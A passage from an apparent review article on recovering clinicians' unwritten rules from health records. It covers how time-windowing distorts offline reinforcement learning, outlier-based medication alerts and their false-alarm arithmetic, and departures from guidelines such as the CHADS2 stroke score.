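| What happened | 50 at 09:00 | Dose doubled at 09:10 | 70 at 10:00 | Raise the dose when pressure falls |
| Same window | Average 65 (08:00–12:00) | Highest dose 0.20 (08:00–12:00) | Average 70 (12:00–16:00) | Double the dose when pressure is on target |
| Previous window | Average 70 (04:00–08:00) | Highest dose 0.20 (08:00–12:00) | Average 65 (08:00–12:00) | Doubling the dose lowers the pressure |

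In the same-window version, the state includes the readings from 10:00 and 11:00, which reflect the drug's effect. Researchers call this look-ahead bias because nobody at the bedside at 09:10 could have known those values. The average of 65 is within the guideline's target of 60–65, so the data appear to show doctors doubling the dose for a patient who did not need it.

A second patient shows why this is dangerous. His pressure also falls to 50 at 09:00 and his nurse also doubles the dose, but he does not respond. His readings of 70, 50, 50 and 50 average 55. The two patients looked the same at 09:10, yet the program puts them in different states because their averages include their responses to the higher dose. If he dies and she survives, the program may learn that raising the dose works at a pressure of 65 and fails at 55. An agent using that rule would give more of the drug to stable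 patients and withhold it from unstable ones.

Tang, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Off by a beat*, a paper on sepsis treatment (*npj Digital Medicine*). Frost and colleagues cite it as finding that taking measurements and treatments from the same window carries a significant risk of look-ahead bias. The recommended remedy is to shift the data by one step, so that each treatment is matched to measurements from the previous window. Sun and Tang pair their data this way.

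The shift keeps future data out of the state, but it still misrepresents what happened to the woman with pneumonia. Her state now covers the quiet period before 08:00, and the fall in blood pressure to 50 is in the next state, where it looks like a result of the higher dose. Frost and colleagues call this causal inversion. From many such cases, a program used to find safety limits could infer that norepinephrine is harmful when blood pressure is normal and that doctors take the risk anyway.

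The shift works well for slow decisions, such as a doctor at noon responding to a trend over the whole morning. It also works when a window boundary happens to fall between the trigger and the response. If boundaries fall at random, a trigger and a response that are *d* minutes apart share a window of *W* minutes with probability

$$P(\text{same window}) = 1 - \frac{d}{W} \quad \text{for } d < W.$$

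With a ten-minute response and a four-hour window, the shifted data reverse the order about 96% of the time (1 − 10/240). Reversal is more common when clinicians react faster, so it affects rules for emergencies most.

### Reversed pairs in real records

To find out how common inversion is, Frost and colleagues used the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV receiving insulin by continuous infusion. Insulin lowers blood glucose, and nurses adjust the rate after each glucose check. The researchers found 39,342 pairs in which a reading above 10.0 mmol/L was followed within four hours by an increase in insulin, with a median delay of 14 minutes. In another 2,049 pairs, a reading below 3.9 mmol/L led to a reduction or a stop, with a median delay of 8 minutes.

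They then cut the records into windows of one, two, three and four hours and matched each action to the previous window. Even with one-hour windows, more than 70% of the pairs fell within a single window and were therefore inverted, and the share rose as the windows got wider. The formula gives similar results for a pair 14 minutes apart, which has a 77% chance of sharing a one-hour window and a 94% chance of sharing a four-hour one.

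Not every inverted pair would lead a program to learn a false rule. The 70% includes cases in which glucose had already been high for hours, so the previous window's average would also have been high and the program would still connect high glucose with more insulin. The problem is worst when a value changes suddenly, as it does for the woman with pneumonia.

Averaging causes two further problems that Frost and colleagues measured. It hides dangerous values, since a glucose reading of 3.0 and a later one of 9.0 average to a healthy 6.0. It also merges separate decisions. If a nurse raises the insulin rate at 08:30 and lowers it at 10:30, the four-hour summary shows one intermediate rate that nobody set.

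Averaging the measurements can reverse a treatment's estimated effect even if the exact treatment times are kept. Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, showed this in a simulation where a measurement moves like a weight on a spring and an action pushes it up. The action was more likely when recent readings were low, much as doctors give vasopressors when blood pressure is low. The researchers averaged the readings over windows of 10, 20 or 25 simulation steps and used a model to estimate the action's effect. With windows of 20 and 25 steps, the model estimated that the action pushed the measurement down.

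When the simulated actions did not depend on the readings, every window width gave the right answer, so the error is a form of confounding. The low reading leads to the action and also predicts what happens next, but averaging removes the low reading from the data. A model that kept the exact time of each reading estimated the effect correctly. The system was very simple, and the researchers gave the models every other parameter in advance, so the experiment shows that a reversal is possible but not how often it occurs in hospitals.

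Collecting more patients does not help. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove a general version of this result that applies beyond medicine. Suppose some patients had a brief fall in pressure during the morning and others had a steady 65, but both groups have the same four-hour average. Doctors then raise the dose for 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. To estimate how a policy of raising the dose for everyone would perform, researchers must weight each treated patient in the first group by 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each one in the second by 1/0.1 = 10. After the averaging, they can't tell which weight applies to which patient. Lee and colleagues show that merged records are guaranteed to determine a policy's value only if all the patients merged together have the same weights.

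### A simulated trial of the consequences

Frost and colleagues tested whether these distortions lead to worse treatment. They used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies for automated insulin systems. Of its 30 virtual patients, they used 18 for training, 6 for tuning and 6 for the final test. A program trained in the simulator acted as a competent but imperfect clinician. It reset the insulin rate at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours, and its decisions became the training records.

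The researchers prepared these records in four ways. One version kept the original decision times, one set a new decision every 10 minutes, and the other two used two-hour and four-hour windows with the one-step shift. They trained three kinds of program on each version. The first used behavioural cloning, which copies the clinician's decisions. The other two used implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, which are forms of offline reinforcement learning designed to improve on the clinician's decisions while staying close to those in the records.

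With the original times, both reinforcement-learning programs clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. With four-hour windows, all three programs did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than programs trained on the original times. Two-hour windows gave results in between. The copying program did especially badly on windowed data. In nearly all its simulated stays, glucose went below 0.6 or above 33.3 mmol/L and the simulation stopped early. This matters for recovering unwritten rules because a program has to represent what clinicians did before anyone can infer why.

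The 10-minute version avoids averaging, but a program trained on it chooses each dose as if it could be corrected 10 minutes later. In the test, a dose could run for two hours, so a rate that would have been safe for a few minutes could become harmful. With this version, only implicit Q-learning improved on the clinician, and only modestly.

The researchers also checked whether off-policy evaluation would have identified the bad programs. They used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a second model on the records to predict the total reward a policy would earn. The predictions were reasonably accurate for the reinforcement-learning programs trained on the original or 10-minute data, but 1.5 to 3 times too high for those trained on windowed data. The evaluation model had learned from the same distorted records, so it assigned high values to the same actions as the programs did. Hospitals would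 have little other evidence for judging a program, since only three of the 50 studies in the review included a prospective trial in patients.

The 60% figure should not be applied directly to sepsis. The simulator's programs received only glucose, the insulin rate, carbohydrate intake and the time of day, whereas an intensive-care record contains many other measurements that might make up for some of the lost information. The decision times were also random, while real clinicians check on sicker patients more often. The trial does not show which pairing is worse, because all the windowed data used the shift.

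### Shorter steps

Time windows would have to be very short to usually separate a response from the event that prompted it. If the response takes 14 minutes, the chance that both fall in the same window is below half only when the window is shorter than 28 minutes.

Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays with sepsis in MIMIC-III. They scored each learned policy by the estimated percentage of patients who would survive under it. The clinicians' score was 94.09. To compare the policies fairly, Sun and Tang tested each one on records divided into steps of each of the four lengths, converting its recommended doses where necessary.

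| Step used to train the policy | Score on one-hour records | Score on four-hour records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82 | 94.87 |
| 2 hours | 96.26 | 94.87 |
| 4 hours | 97.58 | 94.92 |
| 8 hours | 93.33 | 94.37 |

The score of 97.58 is less reliable than the others in that column because, after weighting, it rests on the equivalent of about 26 stays, compared with 47 or more for the others. Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour steps performed best overall, but the evidence is weak because the uncertainty ranges overlap and the four-hour records show almost no difference. The pattern also changed when they used a neural network to estimate the behaviour policy during training.

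Short steps make off-policy evaluation harder because they give the policy more chances to differ from the patients' doctors. Eighty hours of care contain 10 decisions at eight-hour steps but 80 at one-hour steps. If a policy matches the doctors' choice 90% of the time at each step, independently, it matches every choice for about 35% of patients (0.9¹⁰) at eight-hour steps and about 0.02% (0.9⁸⁰) at one-hour steps. Real methods use weights instead of requiring a full match, but they have the same problem. In Sun and Tang's main comparison, the evaluations were effectively based on 26 to 50 stays with one-hour records and more than 300 with eight-hour records.

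Four-hour steps did best on another measure, how well a model could predict the clinicians' summarised actions from the summarised states. The model scored 0.81 with four-hour steps and 0.77 with one-hour steps, where 0.5 is guessing. This score alone is not enough reason to choose four-hour steps for recovering unwritten rules, because it can be high even if many of the state-action pairs are in the wrong order.

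The other scores have the same limitation, because Sun and Tang tested every policy on records already cut into windows. They also excluded stays with less than eight hours of data so that all four intervals would cover the same patients. This may have removed some of the patients who deteriorated fastest, for whom short steps would matter most.

### Keeping the natural decision times

The alternative is to keep each decision at the time it was made. In *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) proposed doing this with a semi-Markov decision process, which adds the time until the next decision to the usual state and action. For the woman with pneumonia, the state at 09:10 would contain every reading up to that moment, including the 50, and the action would be the doubled dose. If her doctor next reviewed the dose at 10:00, the interval would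 be 50 minutes and the next state would include the recovery to 70.

The method must also account for unequal waits between decisions. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a number slightly below 1 for each step. With a fixed discount of 0.95 per step, a reward one decision later is discounted equally whether it comes after 10 minutes or four hours. A semi-Markov method discounts by elapsed time instead. At 0.999 per minute, a reward after 10 minutes keeps 99% of its value and one after four hours keeps 79%. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, only one, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, modelled irregular decision times explicitly.

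Researchers who give up equal intervals need another way to identify decisions to change nothing. For insulin, Frost and Harris (2026) treat every glucose reading as a decision, because that is when a nurse would most likely ask for advice about the dose. Their dataset, *Insulin4RL*, is drawn from MIMIC-IV and contains 376,310 decisions for 12,209 patients. They label a decision "maintain" if the insulin rate changes by less than 0.25 units per hour from 5 minutes before the reading until 30 minutes after it, or until shortly before the next reading if that comes sooner. Otherwise they label it as a change or a stop.

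The "maintain" label is useful for finding unwritten rules about when not to act, which ordinary records seldom reveal. A glucose check with no change in insulin at least suggests that someone had the chance to act. These decisions were also the hardest to predict. A program trained to copy the clinicians scored 0.82 for leaving the rate alone, compared with 0.94 for stopping the infusion.

Some labels will be wrong. A nurse who responds after 40 minutes appears to have done nothing, and late charting can still make a treatment appear to come before the reading that prompted it. Frost and Harris also removed changes of more than 5.5 units per hour as outliers, to keep programs within a safer range. Some of those changes may have been responses to emergencies, and a rule for when to make a large change could not be recovered from the remaining data.

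The same approach is harder to apply to vasopressors. A glucose check is a deliberate act with a recorded time, but a bedside monitor can display blood pressure continuously, and the record does not show when a nurse or doctor looked at it. Researchers could treat every charted reading as a decision, or only readings below some threshold, but if they set a threshold, they would be choosing in advance the trigger they hope to discover.

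Using natural decision times also leaves the periods between decisions unchecked. According to *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026), existing methods that learn treatment in continuous time do not explicitly guarantee safety between interventions. A dose of 0.20 may be right for the woman at 09:10 but push her pressure too high by 09:40. If her next recorded decision is at 10:00, an agent that checks the pressure limit only at decision times would miss this.

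## Learning usual practice and flagging departures from it

The simplest way to recover usual practice is to estimate the behaviour policy, which is how often clinicians take each action for each kind of patient. Software can then raise an alert when a clinician does something that colleagues very rarely do for similar patients. The method requires no reward and no information about which patients survived. It can also detect some omissions, such as when a patient hasn't received a drug that 95% of similar patients got.

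Computer scientists call this conditional outlier detection. "Conditional" means the action must be unusual for the patient's condition rather than unusual overall. Dialysis is rare in most wards but ordinary for a patient whose kidneys have failed.

A group at the University of Pittsburgh did much of the early work. Its main studies date from 2007 to 2016, according to the project page, *Outlier-based clinical monitoring and alerting*. *Conditional anomaly detection methods for patient-management alert systems* (Valko, Cooper and colleagues, 2008) reports an early test, which looked for patients at risk of a dangerous reaction to heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The group's method outperformed the existing screening method.

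### How the software calculates an alert

*Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting* (Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues, 2010), the group's first large study, uses the same reaction as an example. A patient has been on heparin for six days after heart surgery, and his platelet count is below 100 and falling. Unless something else explains the fall, such as bleeding, doctors would typically order an HPF4 test to check for the reaction. If nobody orders it, the software should flag the omission.

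It does so with an anomaly score. For a patient in state *x* and an action *y*, the score is

$$\text{Anom}(x, y) = 1 - P(y \mid x).$$

If doctors ordered the test on 92% of similar past days, leaving it out has a probability of 0.08 and a score of 0.92. Ordering it would score 0.08.

*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) describes in more detail how the models that produce these probabilities are built. The researchers cut each patient's record at 8 a.m. every day. The state includes only what was recorded up to that time, and the action is what doctors ordered over the next 24 hours. For a test such as the platelet count, the state includes the latest value, its slope and the lowest value so far. For a drug, it includes whether the patient is on it and how long ago the order last changed. The state has 9,282 such features in total.

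The researchers then train a separate support vector machine for each action, which finds the boundary that best separates the days when doctors took the action from the days when they did not. The researchers convert a patient's position relative to this boundary into a probability by checking what doctors did for past patients in similar positions. To keep each model simple, they start with the test, drug or procedure that best predicts the action and add others only if doing so improves the prediction, trying at most 15. A clinician could therefore look up which measurements an expected action depends on, which makes these models more useful for finding rules than models that use all 9,282 features.

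In the application stage, the software checks each new patient every morning. It scores the past day's action twice, once against yesterday's state and once against today's, and takes the lower score:

$$\text{Alert}(x_t, y_{t-1}) = \min\{\text{Anom}(x_{t-1}, y_{t-1}),\ \text{Anom}(x_t, y_{t-1})\}.$$

Suppose the missing HPF4 test scored 0.92 against yesterday's state. If the platelets have recovered overnight, the omission may score only 0.20 today, so the alert score is 0.20 and the software raises no alert. If they are still falling and the omission scores 0.95, the alert score is 0.92. This avoids alerts about problems that have already passed, but a real problem can go a full day without an alert. Hauskrecht and colleagues acknowledge that 24-hour steps are poorly suited to emergency drugs such as epinephrine.

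### Testing the alerts on heart-surgery patients

Both papers use the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients at a large teaching hospital in the Pittsburgh area. In the 2012 version, the researchers trained models on 2,878 patients from 2002–04 and tested them on 1,608 from 2005–06. They looked for missing laboratory tests, missing drugs, and drugs that doctors continued when they would usually have stopped them. With 335 tests and 407 drugs, this required 1,149 models. The researchers kept the 706 that scored at least 0.68 for predicting what doctors did, where 0.5 is guessing. For the other 39%, they could not learn usual practice from the records well enough to flag departures from it.

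Fifteen physicians then reviewed 222 alerts about 100 patients, three to each alert. An alert counted as useful if at least two of the three thought so, and 121 (55%) qualified. The rate rose from 25% for alerts with low scores to 66% for those with the highest. The 2010 paper gives a wider range, 19% to 72%, for what appear to be the same alerts. It used a different formula to turn the models' output into probabilities, so the exact figures depend on the formula.

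More unusual decisions were therefore more likely to deserve an alert, but part of the increase comes from the mix of alerts.

| Type of alert | Useful, score below 0.8 | Useful, score 0.8 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Missing laboratory test | 16 of 31 (52%) | 51 of 70 (73%) |
| Drug continued unexpectedly | 22 of 47 (47%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Missing drug | 17 of 45 (38%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| All | 55 of 123 (45%) | 66 of 99 (67%) |

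Alerts about missing tests made up 70 of the 99 strongest alerts but only 31 of the 123 weaker ones, and reviewers found them more useful than other alerts at any score. For drug alerts, usefulness increased only slightly with score, and the evidence comes from few cases. Reviewers may also have agreed to an extra blood test more readily because it seldom does harm.

The 55% might not hold on a working ward, because the researchers chose more high-scoring alerts and favored patients with several alerts to save reviewers time. The reviewers also often disagreed. Depending on the pair, two physicians gave the same answer about usefulness for 59% to 80% of the alerts they both reviewed.

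One useful alert concerned a patient who took levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before surgery. The hospital ordered it for one week, but the patient stayed longer and nobody renewed the order. The software detected this oversight without a written rule.

We can learn more about unwritten rules from the false alerts. In one case, the software recommended continuing heparin two days after surgery, as doctors normally would. But the patient was on the way back to the operating room because of persistent bleeding, which heparin makes worse. This reason for departing from usual practice appeared only in the progress notes, which the software did not read. In another case, the software recommended stopping warfarin, also a clot-preventing drug, because a blood test showed strong suppression of clotting, but the level was not too high for someone with a mechanical heart valve. An agent that followed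 usual practice without knowing these exceptions would have been wrong both times.

Hauskrecht and colleagues also trace false alerts to substitutions. Each model covers only one drug, so when a doctor replaces a drug with an equivalent, the software may report the original drug as missing.

### Intensive care and a live trial

The Pittsburgh researchers also applied the method to general intensive care. Visweswaran, Mezger and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying deviations from usual medical care using a statistical approach*, studied patients who did not get drugs that the models predicted they would get. They acknowledged that unusual care may be intended and justified. In *Data driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, a short report on 24,658 admissions, intensive-care physicians reviewed 250 alerts about missing drugs and 150 about missing tests, and judged 52% of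 them correct.

In 2016 the group published a fuller study of the 24,658 cases. They trained the models on 16,500 cases and generated alerts for the other 8,158. Eighteen intensive-care clinicians assessed 240 of these alerts. The proportion they judged correct ranged from 31% to 61% for drug orders and from 44% to 75% for laboratory orders. Laboratory alerts again did better than drug alerts, this time in a much more varied group of patients.

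All these studies used old records, so they could not show whether an alert changes care. A doctor who forgot a test at 8 a.m. might remember it at 10 without help. A trial with a planned enrolment of 3,000 patients, which began at two Pittsburgh hospitals in June 2025, addresses this. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Real-time NOMA Evaluation*, an intensive-care clinician reviews each live alert alongside the patient's record and contacts the treating team only if the alert seems relevant.

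The software generates alerts for every patient, but the researchers reveal them for some beds and withhold them for others, with beds switching over in stages. The main outcome is how often clinicians act on the issue in each case. According to the trial listing on the website Syfrah (2025), clinicians are expected to review about 30 alerts per unit per day and pass on about five to the bedside. The trial is due to end in June 2027.

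### Screening medication orders

The best-known commercial version is MedAware, which flags prescriptions that are improbable for the patient. Schiff and colleagues published a test of it on past records in 2017. *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, reports that they drew 300 charts for review from 15,693 alerts. According to the review article *Better medicine through machine learning*, the chart review found that three-quarters of the alerts were valid and 75% of those were clinically useful. About 56% of the alerts were therefore both valid and useful.

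A later study of outpatients at two Boston medical centres produced 10,668 alerts. The existing alert system would have missed 68.2% of them, according to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*. Reviewers checked a sample against the charts and found that 92% of the alerts were accurate given the coded data in the record, but only 79.7% were clinically valid. Some alerts, like the heparin alert in Pittsburgh, evidently fit the data but were wrong for the patient.

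Segal and colleagues (2019) tested MedAware on current inpatients at Sheba Medical Center in Israel and reported close to 100 times fewer alerts than with the hospital's older rule-based system. They also reported that MedAware's alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes. The last figure probably means changes per alert. If so, the older system, with 100 times as many alerts, still prompted about 12 times as many changes in total. Whether fewer changes are better depends on how many of the older system's changes helped patients.

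These figures don't measure how many errors the software missed. Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *Machine learning for medication error detection* and found that outlier methods often had more than 75% of their alerts confirmed. Researchers had not systematically measured what proportion of all errors these methods detect. Measuring it would require experts to check orders that raised no alert.

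### Why most alerts can be false

The missing figure matters because unsafe orders are rare. For example, out of 10,000 drug orders, 1% (100) might be unsafe, and the software might flag the least probable 2% (200). The detection rate is the share of the 100 unsafe orders that the software flags.

One of the few measured values comes from Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues (2007), in *Evidence-based Anomaly Detection in Clinical Domains*, who looked for unusual decisions about admitting pneumonia patients to hospital. Their method detected 53% of the cases it should have found, and half of its alerts were correct. Assume a detection rate of 50% for the drug orders. The software then flags 50 unsafe orders and 150 safe ones, so three of every four alerts are false. Another 50 unsafe orders go through without an alert. In general,

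$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{unsafe}) \times P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{flagged})} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.01}{0.02} = 0.25.$$

| Detection rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Unsafe orders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (flagging at random) | 2 | 198 | 98 |
| 25% | 25 | 175 | 75 |
| 50% | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Even if the software caught every unsafe order, half its alerts would be false, because it flags twice as many orders as there are unsafe ones. Flagging fewer orders can make a larger share of the alerts correct, but the software then misses more unsafe orders. For example, if 25 of the 50 least probable orders are unsafe, flagging only those 50 makes half the alerts correct but misses 75 unsafe orders instead of 50.

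A standard measure of accuracy can hide the problem. With a 50% detection rate, the software raises no alert on 9,750 of the 9,900 safe orders, a success rate of 98.5%. Hêche and colleagues cite a model from a hospital in Obihiro, Japan, that predicted which doses of the steroid prednisolone would need correction. It found 95% of the doses that did, but only 1.3% of its alerts were correct, or about 76 false alerts for each correct one.

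The higher rates in Pittsburgh and Boston are compatible with this arithmetic. The Pittsburgh reviewers saw mostly strong alerts, and they could find an alert useful even if the original decision was safe. False alerts also make clinicians less attentive to correct ones. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* found that clinicians at one institution dismissed between 75% and 95% of interrupting alerts on average, depending on the group of alerts. Of the 1,500 alerts, 11 accounted for nearly half of all dismissals.

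### Good innovations and shared errors

Some of the 150 safe orders may be better than usual practice. Suppose the woman with pneumonia is on only 0.10 μg/kg/min of norepinephrine when her doctor adds vasopressin. If 3% of similar patients in the hospital's records got vasopressin at that norepinephrine dose, the order scores 0.97. The formula does not include the patient's outcome, so the score is the same whether the doctor made a mistake or has read a new trial in which early vasopressin saved lives.

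The alerts would continue until enough colleagues had changed their practice and the developers had retrained the model on the new records. The Pittsburgh models learned from patients treated up to 2004, so a treatment the hospital adopted in 2005 would have looked like a departure. In a unit that routinely adds vasopressin at 0.10, the woman's order would raise no alert, but waiting for a higher dose might.

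Conversely, the software can miss an error that most doctors make. If an ordering screen has a default dose that is too high and 90% of doctors accept it, accepting it scores 0.10 and raises no alert. A doctor who notices the error and chooses a safer dose that only 4% of colleagues choose would score 0.96 and get a warning.

Shared errors also limit the detection rate. If 60 of the 100 unsafe orders in the example repeat the same routine mistake, they are too common to be among the least probable 2%. The software can then catch at most 40 of the 100, and even if it catches all 40, 160 of its 200 alerts are false.

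The score therefore measures agreement with colleagues, who may be wrong. An action with a very low probability can still be permitted, since doctors may prefer something else.

More recent systems try to avoid this problem by learning from known errors instead of rarity. Hêche and colleagues found that studies before 2021 relied almost entirely on outlier detection, while later ones increasingly train on labelled examples, such as prescriptions that pharmacists questioned. Such a system can learn to detect even a common error, but only if pharmacists correct it at least some of the time. The labels can also be wrong. One team trained its model on orders that doctors had cancelled, and noted that only about 70% of these were real errors. In *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026) combine machine learning with explicit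 rules for reviewing prescriptions.

### Finding missing exceptions in clinicians' responses

Clinicians' reactions to alerts can help separate justified departures from mistakes. Most hospital alerts follow written rules, such as recommending cholesterol screening for men over 35. If clinicians nearly always dismiss an alert for one group of patients, such as those in hospice care, the rule may lack an exception that clinicians already know.

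Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, searched for such exceptions at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They collected 2,991,823 instances of 139 alerts from 2019 and 2020, and clinicians had accepted 12.3% of these instances. They trained models to predict each response from information available before the alert appeared, including the patient's diagnoses and test results, the type of visit and the clinician's department. They then used three techniques to extract if-then rules for when clinicians are unlikely to accept an alert.

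A group with few alerts could have a low acceptance rate by chance, so the researchers calculated how confident they could be in each rule. In their example, a breast cancer screening alert appeared for 1,000 hospice patients, and clinicians accepted it 16 times. If every acceptance rate is equally likely beforehand, these numbers give a 78% probability that the true rate is at most 2%. The researchers kept a rule only if this probability was above 50% and the rule met several other conditions, including that clinicians had accepted fewer than 2% of the alerts in the group. This left 1,727 suggested exceptions.

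To check the suggestions, they looked through the log of changes hospital staff had already made to the alerts. Changes in the log fully matched 63 suggestions and partially matched 13. Through interviews with clinicians and other staff, they identified another 20 as clinically correct, for a total of 96 helpful suggestions across 18 alerts.

Some of these are real clinical exceptions. One alert warned against prescribing anti-inflammatory painkillers during pregnancy, and the software suggested turning it off on the postpartum ward, where the women had already given birth. Hospital staff had made the same change in August 2020. The software also suggested hiding advice on warfarin starting doses at anticoagulation clinic visits, because almost none of those patients are new to the drug.

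The 96 suggestions would have eliminated 278,807 alerts, or 9.3% of the total. But about 92% of that reduction comes from two administrative alerts, one about recording that a patient has arrived in bed and one about reviewing home medications on admission. Most of the benefit is therefore fewer interruptions, and only a small part comes from recovered clinical knowledge.

Other suggestions would have been dangerous, because a low acceptance rate can come from a bad habit as well as from a justified exception. Staff in one behavioural health department rarely accepted an alert to assess patients who had screened positive for suicidal thoughts, so the software suggested not showing it to them. A reviewer rejected this because a patient's need for assessment doesn't depend on which department the clinician logs in from, and suggested retraining the staff instead. The software also proposed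 turning off a reminder to record children's weights at a hospital mainly for adults, and the reviewer again thought staff might need more training.

Clinicians sometimes type a reason when they dismiss an alert, and these comments can be used to make the distinction. Vanderbilt clinicians wrote 85,886 of them in a year. In *Why do users override alerts?* (2024), Liu, McCoy and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts. For an alert about preventing blood clots, the reasons included bleeding, a low platelet count, a planned procedure, comfort care at the end of life and the patient's refusal. Some clinicians dismissed it only because they were not the patient's main doctor. Bleeding would support a safety rule, but the patient's refusal or the clinician's role would not.

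Five experts rated GPT-4's summaries as more complete than two physicians' summaries (3.4 out of 5, against 2.7) and found no invented reasons. However, the method only works for decisions that already trigger an alert, so it can find exceptions to existing rules but not new rules.

A dismissal is also weak evidence that the clinician was right. Wong and colleagues assessed medication alerts that intensive-care clinicians had dismissed, according to a summary by CRICO, an insurer for Harvard's hospitals. About four in five dismissals were appropriate. The inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug. At that rate, a program that treated every dismissal as a valid exception would learn from inappropriate dismissals about a fifth of the time.

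## Whether departures from written guidelines carry hidden knowledge

A clinician who knows a guideline and departs from it may be applying an unwritten rule that helps the patient, or may be making a mistake. Departures are a good place to look for unwritten exceptions because researchers can compare each decision with the guideline. If the woman with pneumonia gets one litre of fluid instead of the recommended 1.8, and other doctors do the same for similar patients, they may share a reason that a program could recover, or they may share an error that the program would then pass on as advice.

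Much of the evidence concerns atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets blood clots form in the heart. A clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Anticoagulants, drugs such as warfarin that prevent clots, make strokes less likely but serious bleeding more likely, so doctors have to decide which patients should take them.

### Reasons for departing from a guideline

Suppose a guideline recommends an anticoagulant for a patient and the record shows no prescription. At least six reasons could explain this.

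| Reason | Example | Likely trace in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Contraindication (a condition that makes the treatment unsafe) | The patient recently bled from a stomach ulcer | A diagnosis, test result or note from before the decision; other doctors also withhold the drug from such patients |
| Patient's preference | The patient does not want regular blood tests | A note of the refusal, or nothing |
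| Disagreement | The doctor thinks the guideline underrates bleeding | The doctor's notes mention the guideline, but the prescriptions differ from it in a consistent way |
| Habit | The doctor has always used aspirin | The same choice for very different patients, before and after the guideline came out |
| Ignorance | The doctor does not know the guideline | No mention of it in the doctor's notes; prescribing changes once the doctor learns of it |
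| Missing data | Another clinic already prescribes the drug | Outside pharmacy records or a note that contradicts the medication list |

A departure from the guideline could reflect an unwritten rule if the reason is a contraindication that the guideline omits or a disagreement that many doctors share, but not if the reason is a patient's refusal.

Surveys give some idea of how often doctors have each reason for departing from guidelines. *Management of chronic spontaneous urticaria* (Kolkhir, Pogorelov and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 1,140 physicians in 99 countries about a disease that causes long-lasting hives. Nearly all (96%) knew at least one guideline, and 22% said they followed one but deviated from it. Among the 339 who deviated or followed no guideline, 44% relied more on their own experience, 30% thought the guidelines oversimplified the disease, and 20% could not carry out some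 recommendations in their country. Only 9% disagreed with the recommendations.

"Own experience" could mean knowledge of real exceptions or habit. Older and more experienced physicians deviated more often, which fits both explanations. Only 3.5% of the people invited completed the survey, so the percentages may not hold for physicians in general.

The reasons also depend on the illness. In *Perceived barriers to guideline adherence*, 76% of general practitioners saw patients' preferences as a barrier to following advice to wait before giving antibiotics for an infected eye, and 46% thought the advice did not suit their patients. In *A Survey of Saudi General Practitioners on the Use of Thromboprophylaxis Guidelines*, the most common reason for deviating from guidelines for atrial fibrillation was that there were too many to choose from. These are opinions about practice in general, and a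 doctor's reason for a particular decision may be different.

Researchers must first identify the departures, and experts differ in what they notice. Hatsek, Hochberg and colleagues (2024), in *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance*, translated a diabetes guideline into a formal language so that software could compare it with patients' records and, for instance, mark a test as too early, on time or late. The software and three clinicians each assessed the care of 10 patients over an average of about five years. The software made 91% of the comments that at least two of the clinicians had made. Individually, the clinicians made only 75%, 60% and 55% of everyone's combined comments.

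### A stroke score and the doctors who knew it

In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020) tried to separate ignorance from the other reasons for departing from guidelines. They studied the CHADS2 score, which doctors use to estimate the risk of stroke in atrial fibrillation. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, age 75 or over and diabetes, and two points for a previous stroke. A 78-year-old man with diabetes and high blood pressure scores 3. US guidelines from 2006 and 2008 recommended an anticoagulant for scores of 2 or more and aspirin for 0, and allowed either for 1.

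The data came from the US Veterans Health Administration and covered about 113,000 patients with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation and nearly 5,800 physicians between 2002 and 2013. To find out when each physician began to use the score, the researchers searched the physicians' notes for the letters "chads". They counted a physician as aware of the score from the first note that contained those letters.

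The search found no mentions of the score in the first two years of data, before the score had spread, so false matches must be rare. By 2013, almost 70% of the physicians had mentioned it. The search can miss physicians who knew the score but never wrote it down.

Before they first mentioned the score, physicians prescribed anticoagulants to about half their patients, almost regardless of the patient's score. Afterwards, prescribing fell by 4.9 percentage points for patients with low scores and rose by 1.6 points for those with high scores. Physicians who were aware of the score still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases, so ignorance of it explains only a minority of the departures.

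### Estimating who benefits

To judge these departures, Abaluck and colleagues needed to know what would have happened if the physicians had followed the guideline. They could not learn this directly from the veterans' records because of confounding. Even after the researchers adjusted for many patient characteristics, patients on anticoagulants had slightly more strokes than untreated patients, probably because physicians tended to treat those at higher risk.

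The researchers turned to eight randomised trials, in which chance decided who got an anticoagulant. For a patient with characteristics *x*, the benefit is the difference between two risks of having a stroke within a year:

$$b(x) = P(\text{stroke} \mid x, \text{no anticoagulant}) - P(\text{stroke} \mid x, \text{anticoagulant}).$$

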